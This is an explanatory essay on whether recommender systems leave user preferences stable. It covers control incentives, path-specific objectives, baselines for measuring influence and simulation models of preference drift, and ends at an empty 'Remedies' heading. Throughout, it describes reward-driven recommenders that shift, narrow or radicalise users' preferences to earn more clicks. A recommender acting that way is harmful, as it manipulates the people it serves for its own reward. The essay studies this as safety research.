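# Do recommender systems leave user preferences stable, and how could anyone check?

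## What the stability assumption is and why recommender systems put it to the test

A recommender system is software that chooses which items, such as videos, posts, songs or products, each user of a platform sees. It chooses by estimating the user's preferences, meaning their current dispositions to value or pick some items over others. Because what people see can also change what they prefer, recommenders are a frequent example in research on safe AI agents. An agent that earns reward from people's reactions can sometimes earn more by changing the people. Several proposals for safer agents remove the reward for doing so, but they don't address changes that the agent causes during its ordinary work. They therefore keep users safe only if those changes are unlikely to be for the worse, a condition called stability.

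### The recommendation loop

A recommender repeatedly shows a user some items, records the user's reactions and updates its predictions before choosing the next items. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the prediction step as a scoring function. A model trained on past interactions estimates how likely a user is to engage with an item in a given context, such as the time of day or the device. The system then shows the items with the highest scores. In matrix factorisation, which became the dominant method in the late 2000s, around the time of the Netflix Prize competition, the model gives each user and each item a list of typically 20 to 100 numbers. It calculates the score by multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. Each number can work like a position on a scale from comedy to drama, although the model learns the numbers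 from data and nobody defines the scales beforehand.

Engagement is the collective name for responses that a platform can record, such as clicks, likes, watch time, purchases and return visits. Most recommenders optimise primarily for it, according to De Pasquale and colleagues. The code that Twitter once published shows a simple way of combining several responses into one number. As the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains, the system predicted the probability *p* of each kind of response to a tweet, multiplied it by a weight *w* and added up the results:

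score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Tweets with higher scores ranked higher in the feed. The platform, now X, released newer code in January 2026. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* describes a system that still ranks posts by predicted probabilities of engagement, which come from a neural network adapted from the language model Grok-1.

As the cycle repeats, both the user's preferences and the system's estimate of them can change. The estimate changes because reactions to past recommendations become training data for the next version of the model. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) uses the term "embedding bias" for a mismatch between a system's prior estimate of users' preferences and their true preferences. When new data correct such a mismatch, the recommendations change even if the user's preferences have not. The stability assumption concerns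 the preferences themselves, and changes in those are harder to establish because researchers cannot observe them directly and have to infer them from behaviour or surveys.

### Reward, policy and horizon

Reinforcement learning is a way of training a system by reward: the system takes actions, receives a number after each one, and adjusts so as to collect a larger total. The rule that it learns is its policy. For a recommender, the policy turns what the system knows about a user into the next recommendation. Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026), in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, give a concrete case from music streaming. A like earns a reward of 1, and listening earns up to 0.1 more, in proportion to the share of the track that the user plays. Training maximises the expected total for a listening session, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before:

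r₀ + 0.9r₁ + 0.81r₂ + …

The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the training objective includes. For a myopic recommender, that is only the next step. Matveev and colleagues point out that a contextual bandit, a common type of recommendation algorithm that learns from feedback after every choice, is the special case with a horizon of one step. Bandit methods assume that the user's situation at each step does not depend on what the system did earlier. With a longer horizon, the objective also includes the effect of a recommendation on the user's later reactions.

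A reader's comment on Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 post, *Counterfactual control incentives*, shows how much this matters with a small example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user either clicks or leaves after each suggestion. A post about cats gets a click half of the time. A first post about pandas gets one only 40% of the time, but anyone who reads it becomes so interested in pandas that they click on every later panda post. A myopic recommender suggests cats, since 0.5 is more than 0.4. If the objective counts two steps, pandas are the better choice, with 0.8 expected clicks (0.4 + 0.4) against 0.75 (0.5 + 0.25) for cats. Over all five suggestions, the figures are 2 for pandas and about 0.97 for cats. The reward counts only clicks, not interest in pandas, but creating that interest increases the reward because it leads to more clicks later.

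Short horizons can also do harm, and longer ones can sometimes avoid it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of clickbait, which raises engagement now but erodes the user's trust later. A one-step objective always favours clickbait, while a longer one may not. Companies also have commercial reasons to look further ahead. *RecoMind* (2025) attributes repetitive and narrow recommendations to models that account for only the immediate response.

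De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning in recommenders as still largely experimental, but its absence is weak evidence that a recommender is myopic, because other methods can also optimise for longer horizons. At Pinterest, Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, wanted to optimise whether users come back, but found that signal too sparse and delayed to train on directly. They instead used rewards based on what a user does later in the same session, such as saving further items after opening a recommended one. The method also works with ordinary supervised models, which learn to predict recorded outcomes, and Pinterest has deployed it in its home feed, related items, search and notifications.

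### Incentives and side effects

An objective creates a control incentive over something when changing that thing raises reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines the term using diagrams in which arrows represent causal influence. For a recommender that earns reward from clicks, one arrow runs from the choice of posts to the user's opinions and another from those opinions to clicks. A control incentive over a variable is possible when a path like this runs from the decision through the variable to the reward. Whether the incentive exists depends on the quantities involved. It exists if the expected reward would depend on what the system chose, supposing it could choose its effect on the variable separately from all its other effects. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) describes the requirement as ability plus motive. In the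 panda example, the ability exists at any horizon, since the posts change people's interests regardless of what the objective counts. The motive exists only when the objective counts later clicks.

*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) observes that designers can do little about the influence of content on opinion, but they can change the objective that gives the system a motive to alter preferences. They could reward the system for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that altered preferences bring no extra reward. Path-specific objectives generalise this idea by giving the agent no credit for reward gained through a protected part of the world.

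Posts still influence people after the system's incentive to change them is removed. This influence is then a side effect, meaning a change that the system causes but that does not help it meet its objective. Everitt and colleagues state that their concept of a control incentive does not cover side effects, since every optimal policy might push a variable in the same direction without any control incentive over it. The comment with the panda example gives an extreme case in which every available post changes people's opinions, so opinions will change however the system chooses among the posts.

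Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) had drawn the same distinction in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, for recommenders scored on how well they predict clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better or by changing its users to make them easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues note that removing the incentive to change users does not prohibit the system from changing them, and that it may still do so incidentally. They consider removing that incentive often preferable to giving the system an incentive to keep preferences as they are, because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

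### Subtle, manipulable and stable

If only some incidental changes are welcome, the safety of a system without the incentive depends on which changes it tends to produce. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) introduce a useful term for discussing this in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world "delicate" when it is both subtle and manipulable.

A state is subtle when it is hard to specify a reward for it. There may be no defensible ranking of its possible values, or nobody may trust the designers to write one down. Preferences have both problems. A designer who wanted to penalise bad changes in users' political views would first have to say which views are better, and even if there were an answer, it might be wrong to build it into a product. Farquhar and colleagues therefore prefer to remove the incentive to change preferences rather than correct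 it.

A state is manipulable when deliberate action can easily bring about harm. Here, an agent acts deliberately on a state if it has an incentive over that state and influences it, regardless of what goes on inside the agent.

Removing the incentive deals with deliberate action, but the result is safe only if the state is also stable. Farquhar and colleagues define a stable state as one that is robust against unmotivated action, so that side effects are unlikely to be bad. They use a puzzle box to show that something can be both manipulable and stable. It opens easily when pressed in the right spots, but stays shut when someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet.

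Farquhar and colleagues draw a parallel with computer security, where a safe system withstands ordinary use and a secure one withstands attackers. Some services make users type a phrase such as "Delete my_repo" before they erase a code repository. This makes the service safer because hardly anyone types the phrase by accident, but it doesn't make it more secure, because an attacker can type it too. A secret password would help with both. They consider their approach most applicable where a system is safe in this narrow sense but not secure, and they name the manipulation of user preferences as a typical case.

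### Three claims about preferences

Stability is easy to confuse with two stronger claims. One is the static-preference assumption, which holds that preferences do not change at all while the system runs. Designers often build this assumption into their algorithms. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) explain in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* that matrix factorisation and many of its neural successors assume a fixed table of every user's rating for every item. Any effect such an algorithm has on its users' tastes is therefore unintended, because its model cannot represent the change. Carroll and colleagues call the assumption unrealistic. It can make an algorithm tractable, but that is not evidence that people's preferences stay fixed.

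One could also hold that preferences change, but not because of the recommender. When someone moves to another city or has a child, their tastes may shift as they would have anyway. Checking this requires a baseline, meaning an account of how preferences would have developed under a different system or none.

The stability assumption allows for drift and influence. Preferences may well change because of the recommender, but the assumption is that the change is unlikely to be harmful unless the system has an incentive to cause it. Lankireddy and colleagues mention a listener who discovers a new favourite album through a music service, which is influence of a kind consistent with stability. A recommender that made many of its users more hostile, despite gaining nothing from their hostility, would be evidence against the assumption.

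Evidence against one of these claims doesn't necessarily refute the others. A survey in which tastes shift over a year refutes the static-preference assumption but doesn't show what caused the shift. An experiment in which a recommender shifts those tastes also refutes the claim that recommenders have no influence, but stability may still hold. A change counts against stability only if it is for the worse and comes from a system with no incentive to cause it. Harm from a system that does have an incentive to change its users is evidence that preferences can be manipulated, which the proposals for safer agents already assume.

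### Why recommenders are a hard case

Farquhar and colleagues suggest that one kind of preference, a person's political beliefs, might be relatively stable, because most people can think critically while influences pull them in many directions, and because such beliefs already withstand competitive pressure. They do not test this hypothesis. It also depends on people being exposed to varied influences, and De Pasquale and colleagues warn that systems which keep promoting content in line with a user's preferences can narrow what that user encounters. The argument applies less to interests and habits that no one contests, such as a growing taste for one kind of video.

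Designs that came before path-specific objectives reward an agent according to a frozen model of the user's preferences, or rotate agents among copies of an environment so that they have less to gain from changes they cause there. Farquhar and colleagues argue that these designs, like path-specific objectives, produce safe agents only if the part of the world they protect is stable, and they call this a previously unacknowledged limitation. Two of the three had worked on the frozen-model proposal. Krueger and colleagues had already raised the possibility of side effects in 2020, as had Everitt and colleagues in 2021. Farquhar and colleagues added that the safety of the design then depends on those side effects being harmless.

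A recommender makes that condition hard to meet. Someone who uses a puzzle box as a mallet will seldom press the spots that open it, but a recommender that predicts well repeatedly selects the items to which a particular person responds most strongly, even if its objective gives it no reason to change that person. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the content most interesting to someone with a given world-view might also be the content that radicalises them. A system rewarded only for being interesting would then radicalise its users as a by-product. The recommender simulation that they borrowed from Krueger and colleagues was unstable for a simpler reason, because its simulated users grow more interested in whatever the system shows them.

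## Stating the assumption so that it can be tested

An assessor testing stability must decide which of a user's dispositions to examine and what to compare any change with. They must also decide how large a change counts as harm, in which direction and over what period. Assessors who decide differently can reach opposite conclusions from the same data.

### Which state

The word "preferences" covers several things that change at different speeds. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a proposal for governing how AI systems shape what people want, distinguishes four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. Hunger can change a want within hours, while a society's values, according to survey research the paper cites, change as new generations replace older ones. A six-month test could find large changes in what people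 click on and none in their values, but it would be too short to reveal much about values.

Beliefs are another candidate. Kanwal and Tran model them separately from preferences, since people sometimes want something only because they have their facts wrong. In earlier research, they found that correcting students' mistaken folk theories changed their educational preferences. Similarly, a recommender that spreads false health claims could change which treatment a user wants without changing the user's wish to be healthy.

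Carroll and colleagues (2024) use a single variable, θ, for everything that affects how a user evaluates an outcome, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They call it the user's cognitive state. One reason for grouping these together is that current methods for learning preferences from behaviour cannot separate them. Someone who has just eaten breakfast will turn down a second one, and a method that records only the refusal may register a change in taste. Carroll and colleagues doubt that being full should count as a change in what the person values, but an assessor can exclude it only with a method that recognises it. Which state is tested therefore depends partly on the measuring method.

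The choice is also partly ethical. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues protected users' interest in topics but not their loyalty, meaning how likely they were to come back. They assumed that a platform may fairly build loyalty through good service. An assessor worried about compulsive use would want to protect loyalty as well.

Finding that one state of a user is stable does not show that another is. Kanwal and Tran describe a recommender that optimises for immediate enjoyment, shows more and more short, fast-paced content, and may shorten its users' attention spans as a result. An experiment on such a platform that measured only party preference might find no change even if attention spans had shortened.

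### Natural evolution and influence

Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparison with a policy that does nothing. Their definitions use the user's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each outcome according to how the user would evaluate it. The cognitive state θ determines this function, so a path of states θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on describes how the user's evaluations develop. Let π be the recommender's policy and π_noop the policy that always takes a "no operation" action. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over such paths when the system does nothing:

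P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

A policy influences the reward function if it produces any other distribution:

P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | π_noop)

Under this definition, a user's preferences can change without the recommender having influenced them. The recommender can also influence a user whose preferences seem unchanged, by sustaining an interest the user would otherwise have lost.

The definition also covers side effects, which makes it suitable for testing stability. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with a system whose only objective is to act as randomly as possible. Changing anyone's preferences doesn't further that objective, but if the random actions happen to change them, the system has influenced its users. However, the definition only records whether there was influence, so it doesn't distinguish trivial changes from dramatic ones or welcome changes from harmful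 ones.

It also requires an action that amounts to doing nothing. Unlike a robot, which can stand still, a feed has to show something, and an empty page would send its users elsewhere. The problem arises even in a toy example by Carroll and colleagues, in which a recommender can show either ordinary news or clickbait. They treat news as the do-nothing action because a site that ranks items by upvotes would probably show it by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. On live platforms, "no intervention" usually means that the existing recommender keeps running. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* uses the phrase this way, for a platform that goes on recommending a category according to its existing estimate of users' tastes. Carroll and colleagues still consider the do-nothing policy useful for theoretical analysis, but they advise more caution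 about influence where the policy is especially hard to specify.

### Choosing a baseline

In practice, an assessor has to replace the do-nothing policy with a baseline that somebody can observe or simulate. The simplest is the user's initial preferences, which only need to be measured at the start. Farquhar and colleagues consider this baseline workable where designers expect little change. But using it means attributing every later change to the recommender, including changes that come with age or a new job. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, call it very crude and warn that a system trained only to stay close to it would act to keep its users' preferences static.

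Comparing with no recommender at all comes closer to what people usually mean by influence. For YouTube, the comparison is with what a user would have watched without recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) say that earlier evaluations lacked this comparison and so could not isolate the algorithm's effects. Taking away the whole platform is easier to arrange, but it removes much more than the ranking. Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment in which people lost access to Facebook before the 2018 US election. Their political polarisation fell, but so did their news consumption, so the result does not isolate the recommender's effect.

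A random recommender shows users content from the same platform without selecting it for them. Carroll and colleagues (2022) use it as a substitute for an ideal that nobody can observe, a user who can survey and process all the available content without help. Random selection at least prevents the system from steering users. Their preferences can still change, and in the paper's simulation they drifted in the opposite direction from where the trained recommenders pushed them. Comparing users only with their starting point would therefore have understated the recommenders' effect. The weakness of this baseline is that a random feed still reflects the mix of content in the catalogue. If half of the catalogue is celebrity gossip, so is about half of the feed, and few people would call the resulting tastes natural.

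One advantage of chronological feeds is that some platforms actually run them. When Twitter introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept 1% of users on the chronological one, which later gave researchers a comparison group. Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, explain that such a feed is not neutral, because it rewards accounts that post often, has no defence against spam and can contain a higher proportion of borderline content than a more sophisticated ranking. On Facebook, someone would have to decide whether the feed includes posts from groups or posts that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item in order of upload would be essentially useless.

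The remaining option is to use an older policy that the assessor trusts as the baseline. Farquhar and colleagues consider a trusted policy the most principled baseline for their method, provided that designers can simulate how users would have developed under it. An older version of the recommender also suits the decision platforms usually face, which is whether to replace one system with another. However, the comparison shows only the difference between the two systems. If both make users more hostile by the same amount, the measured influence is zero. Trusting the older policy also means assuming that its side effects are acceptable, which is close to what a test of stability is supposed to find out.

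Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023), in *Making Amplification Measurable*, conclude that no baseline is universally correct or neutral and recommend comparing several algorithms. They measure how widely content spreads and deliberately hold users' behaviour constant, so their method does not measure changes in preferences. Their advice about baselines also applies to measuring those changes.

### An invented example

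In an invented example, political items make up 20% of a group's clicks at the start. After six months, the share is 35% under the recommender. Similar groups reach 30% under a random feed and 22% under a chronological one.

| Baseline | Political share in the baseline | Measured influence of the recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 20% | 15 points |
| Random feed | 30% | 5 points |
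| Chronological feed | 22% | 13 points |

If the assessor tolerates up to 10 points, the recommender passes against the random feed and fails against the other two baselines. All three results are calculated correctly. The 15 points include the effects of everything that happened in those six months, such as an election campaign. The 5 points may be low because the random feed itself drew people towards politics, perhaps because much of the catalogue was political. The 13 points depend partly on which accounts people followed and how often those accounts posted. The random and chronological feeds differ by 8 points, more than the 5 points between the recommender and the random feed.

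Another problem with the example is that clicks depend on what is on offer. If people click on political items as readily as on others, a feed in which 35% of the items are political will produce a 35% share of political clicks without any change in taste. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing people's choices in a fixed context when preferences are not directly observable. The assessor could show all the groups the same set of items after six months. If the differences between the groups disappeared, the original figures would have reflected the feeds rather than the users.

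### How much change counts as harm

The size of a system's influence on a user's preferences is not enough to show whether the influence is harmful. In an example by Carroll and colleagues, a system can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob now never wants to see conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them, but as a conspiracy theorist he would always want to see them. The two versions of Bob disagree about whether the change was bad, and the mathematics does not determine which of them should decide. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematical structure can also describe influence that seems desirable, as in their example of an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired user into an energetic state.

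A cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the user would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing, a condition Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability. This protects both versions of Bob, but in many settings only the do-nothing policy satisfies it, so failing it is weak evidence of harm. Kanwal and Tran instead propose asking whether people endorse the course of events given their final preferences. This rule allows more policies, but a system that changes people thoroughly enough also changes the preferences used to judge it. Carroll and colleagues cite the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who makes a similar objection to judging a nudge only by what people think afterwards and prefers to require their approval both before and after.

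With path-specific objectives, designers don't have to say which preferences are better, but an assessor who wants to show that side effects are unlikely to be bad must still say what "bad" means. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that they could not score the outcomes of their recommender simulation as good or bad, because they did not really understand what desirable behaviour towards preferences would be. It may be enough, though, for assessors to agree on a few clearly bad outcomes, such as greater support for political violence, and leave other changes unjudged.

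The assessor also has to decide how many people a change must affect. If 2% of users move by 50 points and the rest do not move, the average shift is 1 point. A limit on the average would miss this group, which might be the one that matters most.

The period matters because people and publishers adapt. According to the 2023 article by Stray and colleagues, users in some experiments took three to six months to adjust to a new algorithm. After Facebook reduced the visibility of sensationalist posts about health and politics, some publishers turned to sensationalist posts about crime. An experiment lasting a few weeks would miss such responses. A longer one can detect them, but its comparison group becomes less reliable because people with the old feed still interact with people who have the new one. Stray and colleagues doubt that a constantly changing platform ever reaches a long-run state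 that anyone could measure.

### Limits on the size and speed of influence

Kanwal and Tran turn these choices into a constraint that they call bounded influence. At each step *t*, they compare users' average preference state under the recommender's policy π with the average under a baseline policy π₀:

Δ(t) = d(average θₜ under π, average θₜ under π₀)

Here, *d* is some measure of distance and θ covers only preferences, since Kanwal and Tran track beliefs separately. The recommender is acceptable if the gaps, added up over the whole period, stay within a budget *B*, and if no single gap exceeds a limit δmax:

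Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δmax for every t

In the invented example, suppose the assessor measures once a month and the gaps grow evenly. Against the chronological feed, the gap reaches 13 points and the six monthly gaps add up to 45.5. Against the random feed, the gap reaches 5 points and the sum is 17.5. With a budget of 40 for the sum and a limit of 10 for the gap, the recommender again fails against the chronological feed and passes against the random feed.

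Kanwal and Tran intend δmax as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits the size of the gap. If the limit is 10, a recommender that opens a gap of 9 points in a single month passes, while one that adds a point each month fails in the eleventh. A limit on speed would have to apply to how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The budget adds up the gap from every month, so a constant gap of 2 points exceeds a budget of 40 in the twenty-first month, even if nothing has changed since the first. The formula also compares averages, so it does not detect influence that moves half of the users one way and half equally far the other way. The 2024 definition by Carroll and colleagues would detect this, since it compares whole distributions.

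The constraint is still useful for testing stability. Kanwal and Tran apply it to changes that a system causes as a by-product as well as to deliberate ones, and it replaces "any difference" with a stated amount. They leave open how to represent the layers of preference, which distance to use, how large *B* and δmax should be, and which policy should serve as the baseline, and they regard these as research questions that involve value judgements as well as facts. A distance also has no direction, so a system that helps people out of an addiction uses up the budget just as one that draws them into it does. They accept that limiting departures from a no-intervention baseline is inadequate where people are already on a harmful path.

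### Why refuting stability is easier than confirming it

Farquhar and colleagues note that a single example can show that a system is unstable. The example has to be a natural behaviour, meaning one that does not aim at the protected state, and it has to lead to bad outcomes. They describe proving stability as an open challenge, because the proof would have to cover every behaviour that might occur in ordinary operation. If a state is manipulable, some sequence of actions changes it for the worse, and a system could in principle take those actions while pursuing something else. They therefore call proof of stability "contingent, empirical, and a matter of degree".

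Stability means that side effects are *unlikely* to be bad, so one radicalised user among millions does not disprove it. A counterexample has to involve a kind of recommender that people might really build, and the harm has to be a likely result of its operation. A simulated counterexample also depends on how its programmers made the users respond. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues write that many real-world domains do not appear to be stable, and they cite the recommender simulation by Farquhar and colleagues as the demonstration. Users in that simulation grow more interested in whatever they see, which may not be true of real users.

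It takes many favourable results to show that harmful recommenders are rare. Suppose that an assessor tests 100 recommenders chosen at random from all those in use and finds no harm in any of them. If 3% of all recommenders were harmful, a sample of 100 would contain none about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The assessor could therefore be fairly confident that the share is below 3%. That limit may not hold for the systems that companies build next year, because existing systems are not a random sample of them.

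A narrower claim is easier to support. For example, an assessor might claim that, compared with a chronological feed, recommenders that rank by the predicted chance of the next click will not raise support for political violence among a particular platform's adult users by more than one percentage point within a year. An experiment could contradict that claim, and repeated failures to contradict it would count in its favour. The claim would not cover teenagers, other platforms or a recommender that ranks by watch time.

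## Simulation test one: do preferences drift when nothing aims to change them?

In a simulation, the programmer knows every user's preferences exactly, which is never true of a live platform. The programmer can also remove a recommender's incentive to change those preferences and see whether they change anyway. Farquhar and colleagues removed this incentive on a simulated content platform built by Krueger and colleagues, and the preferences still drifted.

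### The simulated platform

The platform has ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type has a level of interest in each article type, which Farquhar and colleagues use as the probability of a click. These interests are the preferences in the test. Each user type also has a level of loyalty, which determines how often its members visit.

At every step, the recommender, a small neural network, chooses which kinds of article to show ten visitors and earns a reward of 1 for each click. Each click also raises the loyalty of the visitor's type by 0.03. Seeing an article raises the type's interest in that kind of article by 0.003, whether or not the visitor clicks. The simulation then rescales the type's ten interests so that their squares add up to 1. A run lasts 2,000 steps.

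Krueger and colleagues base the interest rule on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to find a claim more believable if they have seen it before. Research they cite found this effect after a single exposure to a fake news story, though not for statements as implausible as the world being a perfect cube. But people can find a story more believable without wanting more stories like it, and Krueger and colleagues say only that greater interest "presumably" follows.

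### One update by hand

Suppose a user type starts with equal interest in all ten article types. Since the squares must add up to 1, each interest is √0.1, or about 0.316, which means a 32% chance of a click. The recommender now shows this type an article about sport. Interest in sport rises from 0.3162 to 0.3192, the squares add up to 1.0019, and the simulation divides all ten interests by the square root of that number:

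sport: 0.3192 / 1.00095 ≈ 0.3189

each other topic: 0.3162 / 1.00095 ≈ 0.3159

One showing raises the chance of a click on sport by 0.27 percentage points and lowers the chance for each of the other topics by 0.03 points. If the user clicks, the type's loyalty also rises, say from 0 to 0.03. A type's share of visits is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its loyalty, so if all types started with equal loyalty, this type's share grows from 10% to about 10.3%.

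These steps are small, but they accumulate. After about 380 showings of sport and nothing else, the chance of a click on sport is 90%, and the chance for every other topic has fallen to about 15%. The other interests fall only because of the rescaling, which lowers them whenever one interest rises. A real person can take up sport without losing interest in cooking. After 100 clicks, if no other type has clicked, this type makes up 69% of all visits.

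### Drift without the incentive

The incentive to change users comes from how the recommenders are trained. Every ten steps, training compares a population of recommenders and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. This can favour a recommender whose earlier choices made its users easier to predict. Farquhar and colleagues removed this advantage by scoring each recommender as if it had not influenced its users' preferences. They tried three stand-ins for these preferences: the users' initial preferences, preferences simulated under a random recommender, and preferences from a simple rule in which each user's preference for their favourite topic slowly grows.

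They ran the experiment 100 times, each with a different random seed. They measured drift as the cosine distance between initial and current preferences, which is 0 if a user's relative interests have not changed and 1 if the old and new interests have nothing in common. Removing the incentive slowed the drift by similar amounts in all three versions, and slightly more with the simulated random recommender, but preferences kept drifting in every version. Accuracy and the rate at which loyalty changed stayed about the same.

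Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift. Farquhar and colleagues also tested an earlier proposal by Krueger and colleagues, which rotates recommenders among copies of the platform. At first, this slowed learning and preferences drifted less. Later it made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift increased. An accurate recommender finds a user's favourite topic and shows it repeatedly, and each showing strengthens the user's interest in it.

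The random recommender and an accurate one push users in different directions, but the cosine distance measures only how far users move from their starting point. Random recommendations add the same amount to every topic on average, while the rescaling takes most from the strongest interests, so users drift towards equal interest in everything. Accurate recommendations concentrate their interest on a few topics.

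Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the environment is unstable because preferences drift even when the recommender has no incentive to change them. But they could not score the changes as good or bad, so the drift shows only that such a recommender can influence these simulated users. Someone who considers a strong interest in one topic harmless could accept all the measurements and still disagree that the environment is unstable.

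### When liking feeds on itself

Other researchers have analysed the same loop mathematically, using different rules for how users respond. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, make the change depend on the user's reaction. Interest in an item is a number μ, which can be positive or negative, and the chance of a click is 1/(1 + e^(−μ)). Each showing changes the interest by a fixed amount δ:

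μ → μ + δ after a click, μ → μ − δ without one

At an interest of 1, the chance of a click is 73%, so the average change is 0.73δ − 0.27δ, or 0.46δ. At an interest of −1, the average change is −0.46δ. If δ is positive, mild likes and dislikes both tend to become strong.

Jiang and colleagues prove conditions under which a user's interest in an item becomes extreme if the user keeps seeing it forever. If there is a threshold above which interest always has some chance of rising and below which it always has some chance of falling, then interest will at some point exceed any limit. This condition is weak. Even interest that usually falls back can meet it, because a long enough run of chance steps in the same direction will eventually carry it past any limit. Interest will move away without limit and never return if the steps also have a maximum size and, far enough from the threshold, the average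 step points outwards by at least some fixed amount. The click rule meets these conditions for every positive δ.

They also simulated five recommenders, each choosing five items at a time from a pool of 100. One was given the user's exact current interests and always showed the top five items. It wasn't designed to change those interests, but it changed them faster than two standard bandit algorithms, which had to estimate them from clicks. The random recommender changed interests the slowest. The recommender that picked the items with the largest δ changed them fastest by far, and that strategy also produces the most clicks in the long run. Under every recommender except the random one, users' strongest interests soon narrowed to five items.

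In this model, a click on one chess video has no effect on interest in the next. Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021), in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, drop that assumption and study a recommender based on matrix factorisation, where a reaction to one item changes the predictions for similar ones. The system gives an item a score *s* and converts it into a predicted probability *p* that the user will like it. For positive scores, the true probability is somewhat higher:

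true probability = p + γ(1 − p)r(s), where r(s) = 2.33 · s · e^(−s²)

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the user's sensitivity. For negative scores, *p* replaces (1 − *p*), and the true probability is lower than the prediction. The effect fades when a score is very high or very low, to represent people who already have firm opinions.

Suppose an item has a score of 0.5 and a user has a sensitivity of 0.5. The system predicts a 62% chance that the user will like the item, but the true chance is 79%. Since the user likes it more often than predicted, the system raises the score. If the system learns only from this item, with a learning rate of 1 and an item vector of length 1, the score rises to 0.67 and the prediction to 66%. By then the true chance is 83%, so the system raises the score again.

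Kalimeris and colleagues prove that, if the items vary along every dimension of taste in the model, preferences in this process can stay fixed only when the user is completely indifferent, with every score at zero. This equilibrium is unstable, and from any other starting point the vector representing the user's preferences grows longer at every step. In simulations with synthetic items, film ratings and song ratings, the probability that a user liked a given item moved towards 0 or 1, and it moved faster for more sensitive users.

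This model has limited application to real people because it makes the user's true preference depend on the system's current estimate, not on how many similar items the user has already seen. If the system stopped learning, the user's preference would stop changing, even if the user watched the same kind of video every day.

### When preferences settle

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, use a rule called biased assimilation, in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Preferences *p* and items *q* are both vectors of length 1. Their product p·q, the user's affinity for the item, runs from −1 to 1. After each recommendation, the simulation calculates

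p + η(p·q)q

and rescales the result to length 1. The step size η sets how strongly the user responds. If the system keeps recommending one item, the user's preferences settle on that item when the initial affinity is positive and on its exact opposite when it is negative. With η = 0.1 and an initial affinity of 0.5, affinity reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations and 0.995 after thirty. With an initial affinity of −0.5, it reaches −0.83 and −0.995.

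A recommender in this model needs little information about its users, because any item they like a little will soon become their favorite if it keeps being recommended. One consequence is what Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse", in which people with somewhat different tastes become alike because they all receive the same item close to their tastes. This can happen even if the population does not split into opposing camps. Repeatedly showing users the item closest to their initial tastes also changes those tastes, unless the match is exact.

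The users in the analysis by Lankireddy and colleagues move towards whatever they see, whether they like it or not. If *w* is the recommended item and ψ the user's preference vector, then

ψ → ψ + β(w − ψ)

The sensitivity β shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of recommendations so far. The recommender is a contextual bandit that wrongly treats preferences as static. A parameter *a* controls how strongly it favours the items it currently estimates to be best; at *a* = 0, it chooses at random.

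Under this rule, preferences always end up at some weighted average of the available items, so they cannot grow without limit. The number of possible end points depends on *a*. With random recommendations there is only one, the plain average of all items. For example, if the items are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71), a user who starts at (0.7, 0.2) and another who starts at (0.2, 0.7) will both end up at about (0.57, 0.57). Lankireddy and colleagues prove that there is only one end point whenever *a* is below 2/‖W‖², where ‖W‖ measures the combined size of the item vectors. For these three items that limit is 1, which is conservative. In their simulations, three users with different starting points still ended up together at *a* = 7 and separated at *a* = 8.

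Their analysis also shows that accurate predictions are not evidence of stable preferences. With one user, the bandit's estimate converges to the user's actual preferences, even though the bandit assumes that these never change, and eventually the only prediction error left is noise. The user's tastes might have changed completely by then, but someone checking only the accuracy of the predictions would not notice.

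When the bandit serves several users, it can also make one person's tastes depend on another's. It has little data on people who visit rarely, so it may treat them like frequent visitors with similar profiles. In one simulation, a user who accounted for 2% of visits received the same recommendations as a similar user who accounted for 49%, and came to share that user's preferences. In another, with 100 users, around 70 ended up with the same favourite item.

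### Remedies

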